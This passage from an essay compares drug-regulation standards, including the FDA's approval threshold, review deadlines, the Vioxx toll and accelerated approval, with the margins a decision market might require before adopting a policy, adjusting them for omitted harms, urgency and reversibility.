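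chance of passing × profit from approval > cost of the trial.

*Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) uses $200 million as the cost of a trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, a threshold of 27.9% gives a useless drug an expected profit of $279 million before the cost of the trial, so the trial is worth running. At a threshold of 2.5%, the expected profit is $25 million, which is less than the trial costs.

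*Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) proves that useless drugs make up at most a quarter of approvals if the threshold is no more than a quarter of the trial's cost divided by the profit from approval. That limit is 5% in this example and 12.5% for a drug whose profit would be only $400 million. The higher limit for less profitable drugs fits the suggestion in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* that the FDA might loosen the standard for them.

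Hanson's proposal fee works like the cost of a trial. In the numerical model, a proposal picked at random has a 34% chance of passing a margin of 0.6. Under Hanson's illustrative rules, proposers break even at 10%, so people could make money by submitting proposals indiscriminately. Preventing that would require raising the fee from $100,000 to about $340,000. A government that lowers its margin may therefore need to raise its fee or cut its reward.

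### Faster review after 1992

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for deciding most applications by a deadline. The economists Tomas Philipson and Eric Sun estimate that faster reviews under this law and its renewals produced gains worth $18 billion to $31 billion, and that any loss of safety cost at most $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. In an earlier paper with other economists, Philipson estimated that faster access saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn caused the loss of at most about 56,000.

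These estimates may greatly understate the harm done by the painkiller Vioxx, which was on sale from 1999 to 2004. Philipson's team put its death toll at 1,349, based on reports that patients, doctors and companies voluntarily sent to the FDA. In 2005 the FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues used patients' medical records to estimate that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease. If 44% of these cases were fatal, Vioxx killed between 39,000 and 62,000 people. With each year of life valued at $100,000 and future years discounted at 9%, even 39,000 deaths are a loss of about $32 billion, more than the highest estimate of the gains from faster review.

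Another FDA official objected that Graham's estimate of deaths came from a model built on assumptions. It is also unknown whether a slower FDA would have rejected Vioxx. But the example shows how much our judgment of a lenient rule can depend on a single rare error, and an average over a few years may not include one.

Deadlines may also cause harm. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter found that drug approvals bunched in the two months before a deadline. The Harvard Gazette (2008) reported that drugs approved in those two months were two to three times as likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons as drugs approved in the months after the deadline.

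The FDA did its own analysis of 314 drugs and found a weaker pattern. Companies or regulators had withdrawn 5 of the 88 drugs approved just before a deadline (5.7%) and 6 of the 226 others (2.7%). With only 11 withdrawals, a difference this large could easily arise by chance. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems. If they are right, the FDA could avoid some of the harm by giving reviewers more time on difficult cases, without raising the standard of evidence for every drug.

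The FDA also has an accelerated route for drugs that treat serious conditions. It lets companies show an effect on a substitute measure, such as the size of a tumour, and confirm the benefit to patients later. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* notes that drugs approved through expedited routes more often need safety action afterwards. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an estimate that they are 3.5 times as likely to receive the FDA's most serious warning. The FDA may still have been right to approve them, since their patients often had few alternatives.

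The agency has kept looking for ways to speed up. In June 2025 it announced vouchers meant to cut some reviews to one or two months. In January 2026 it issued draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) approves of the draft for treating that earlier evidence as information from before the study rather than as subjective belief. But *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) notes with some disappointment that the first method the draft proposes for designing such trials is to calibrate them to a fixed rate of false approvals. That method could make trials smaller or quicker, but the standard would still not depend on how deadly the disease is.

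### Why policies are harder to judge than drugs

A drug trial measures a defined outcome in patients assigned at random, and the FDA can estimate how often a drug causes liver damage. A decision market only forecasts its outcome, and nobody runs a trial on the values the index omits. The 0.3 points in the numerical model is a guess because a city can't look up how much the average policy harms things it has never measured.

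A modest margin is fairly safe even if that guess is wrong. With a margin of 0.6, the city gains 25.8 points from 100 proposals if policies do no omitted harm, compared with 28.2 with no margin. If each adopted policy does 0.6 points of omitted harm, the city gains 5.6 points with the margin but loses 1.8 without it. A margin of 2 is much harder to defend because it gives up 17.8 points if there is no omitted harm.

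The evidence that drug regulators are too cautious may not apply to decision markets, where wrongly approving a policy can be a less visible error than wrongly rejecting one. When the FDA approves a dangerous drug, the victims are easier to see than the people who die waiting for a good one. When a city approves a fertiliser subsidy, the index includes the larger harvest, but no official figure includes the damage to the river. Officials who want credit for a rising index might then set the margin too low.

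### When to lower the threshold

The argument for a looser standard for pancreatic cancer drugs does not imply a lower margin for policies that address severe problems. The FDA's standard limits the chance of error regardless of the stakes. A margin is measured in index points, so a policy that could prevent a disaster already has an advantage. Suppose an emergency measure against an epidemic has a 70% chance of gaining 10 points and a 30% chance of losing 1. Its average gain is 6.7 points, which exceeds every margin in the table. A lower-bound rule that required the chance of a loss to be below 5% would reject it. That rule, like the FDA's 2.5% standard, should depend on how severe the problem is.

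The margin needs no adjustment for a worsening status quo if the index measures the decline, because traders already include it when they forecast the index without the policy. The margin should be lower if the policy would slow a decline that the index omits. Suppose a policy does 0.3 points of omitted harm but also prevents 0.2 points of damage to a dying lake, which the index also omits. The net omitted harm is 0.1 points, so the best margin falls from 0.6 to 0.2.

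Urgency is a better reason to shorten the test than to lower the margin. If cases in an epidemic double every five days, they will increase about sevenfold during Hanson's two weeks of trading. A city could decide in two days instead, but the prices would probably be noisier. If the error variance doubled, the best margin would rise from 0.6 to 0.9, but an emergency measure with a forecast gain of 6.7 points would still pass easily.

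Easy reversal can justify a lower margin, because people can correct omitted harm before much of it builds up. If they would notice and fix most of the harm from a congestion charge within a few months, reducing it from 0.3 points to 0.06, the best margin would be only 0.12. This allowance should replace the reversibility premium, which already adds less to the margin for policies that are easy to undo.

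A city that lowers its margin for reversible policies should also pay people, from the day each policy starts, to look for harms outside the index, because being able to withdraw a policy doesn't ensure that its harms are found quickly. Vioxx was easy to take off the market, but it stayed there for five years before its maker withdrew it. Britain combined its more lenient approach in the 1960s with a system for following up side effects, whereas the United States recorded only a quarter as many side-effect reports as Canada did in 1971.
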